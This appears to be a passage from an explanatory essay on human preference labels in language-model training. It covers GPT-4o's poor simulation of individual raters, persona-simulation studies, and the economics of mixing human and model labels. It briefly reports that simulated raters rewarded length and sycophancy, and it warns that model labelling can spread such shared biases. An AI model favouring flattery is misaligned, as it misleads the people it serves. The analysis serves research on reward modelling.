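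The last column of the table shows results for the participants themselves. Its first two rows compare each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round.

| | GPT-4o, reading real conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the person's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Put two models in the person's order | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
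| Ranked the model in the last position best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

The second row is converted from the researchers' rank correlations. The models were in random order, so each position should have ranked first 25% of the time. People came close, while GPT-4o strongly favoured whatever it read first.

GPT-4o was much better at predicting the group. It put the four models in the same overall order as people did when it held its own conversations. When it read people's real conversations, it swapped only the top two, which people had also barely separated. This agreement is limited evidence, though, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways and the two tuned ones had a clear lead. *SimBench* (2025) tested group predictions more widely, on 20 datasets of human behaviour, and reports that the best of 45 models closed only about 41% of the gap between a uniform guess and people's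 actual answers.

Random guessing would pick a person's favourite 25% of the time, so 40% is some improvement. But the researchers' figures imply that about a third of people ranked the individually tuned model first, so always naming that model would have done as well as the GPT-4o that held its own conversations. The 68.8% used for comparison may also overstate people's consistency, because they might match their own rankings less well a week later.

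The simulated raters rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as people did. GPT-4o therefore reproduced biases that people share but little of what distinguishes one person from another. Its conversations were also more alike than real ones. Participants raised subjects such as abortion and immigration, but GPT-4o rarely did.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later work has tried better models and better information about raters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 up to eight of a rater's past judgements. Across 32 raters, this improved predictions by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same models without examples. The raters' spoken explanations helped most, while records of what they clicked and how long they read often made predictions worse. The models had most trouble with raters who often had no preference or who disagreed with the consensus.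 A developer would most want to simulate the raters who disagree, since a pooled model already serves the others.

Knowing more about a person may help a model predict their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes simulations of 2,058 Americans, each built from hundreds of that person's survey answers. The simulations predicted answers with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. However, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas produced much the same preferences about designs as a generic one. Survey answers may be easier to predict from other survey answers than taste is from a personal description.

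Newer models have so far been given easier or different tests. *MIMESIS* (2026) scored models out of 100 on how closely they conversed like real users. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 76.5, while a small model trained for the purpose scored 94.0. But a model can converse like a person without choosing the same answers. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested preference models on pairs in which one answer followed a particular user's criteria and the other violated them. The best model was right 75.94% of the time. Repeating the PRISM-X test with a model from late 2026 would be more informative than either.

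### What people's choices are still for

Developers can reward checkable answers automatically, and can now have a language model grade other answers against a written rubric. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Project Lily show that developers still pay people to choose between answers, but not how much of each company's training depends on those choices.

The Skywork results suggest that people add more to judgements of preference than to judgements of correctness. The combined verdicts of all the language models used for labelling beat the team's best preference model on two tests of correctness, by 89.6% to 87.2% and by 87.8% to 83.4%. The preference model, which had learned from human-guided labels, was better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes, by 79.8% to 75.7%. Liu and colleagues also found language models more efficient and reliable than their raters on maths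 and code, yet their raters gave priority to objective pairs, where language models with tools need the least human help. Raters might be more useful on questions of taste, though several people would then have to label each pair to show how much they disagree.

Human choices are also the obvious way to test whether people like a finished assistant. PRISM-X found that GPT-4o imitated its participants poorly, a result that required real participants for comparison.

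### Fewer human labels, or copies of them

The financial case for a small, carefully checked set of human labels is strong. Liu and colleagues give example prices of 50 cents for a human label and 5 cents for a model label guided by human examples. A budget of $50,000 would buy either 100,000 human labels or a mix of 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided model labels. Their experiments suggest the mix is the better purchase, provided the human labels are good. Raters with time and a search engine could also catch faults that hurried crowdworkers missed, such as the dead links in Anthropic's early data.

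The objection is that model labels spread the preferences that people and models already share to many more pairs. Suppose most of Skywork's raters liked bulleted lists. Their labels would serve as examples for the language models, and the preference model trained on those labels would help decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. A preference held by fewer than 20 people could then affect 26 million pairs. Agreement between the language models and the preference models wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would have learned from the same labels. The language models also have preferences from earlier training on human judgements, which may be why GPT-4o favored length and sycophancy much as people did.

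The pipeline did more than copy. It also reversed many existing labels, and people agreed with most of the reversals. But people who share a bias will approve labels that contain it. A developer could test for this by setting aside some pairs, including contested ones, for raters who had no part in the pipeline and don't see the models' notes or verdicts.
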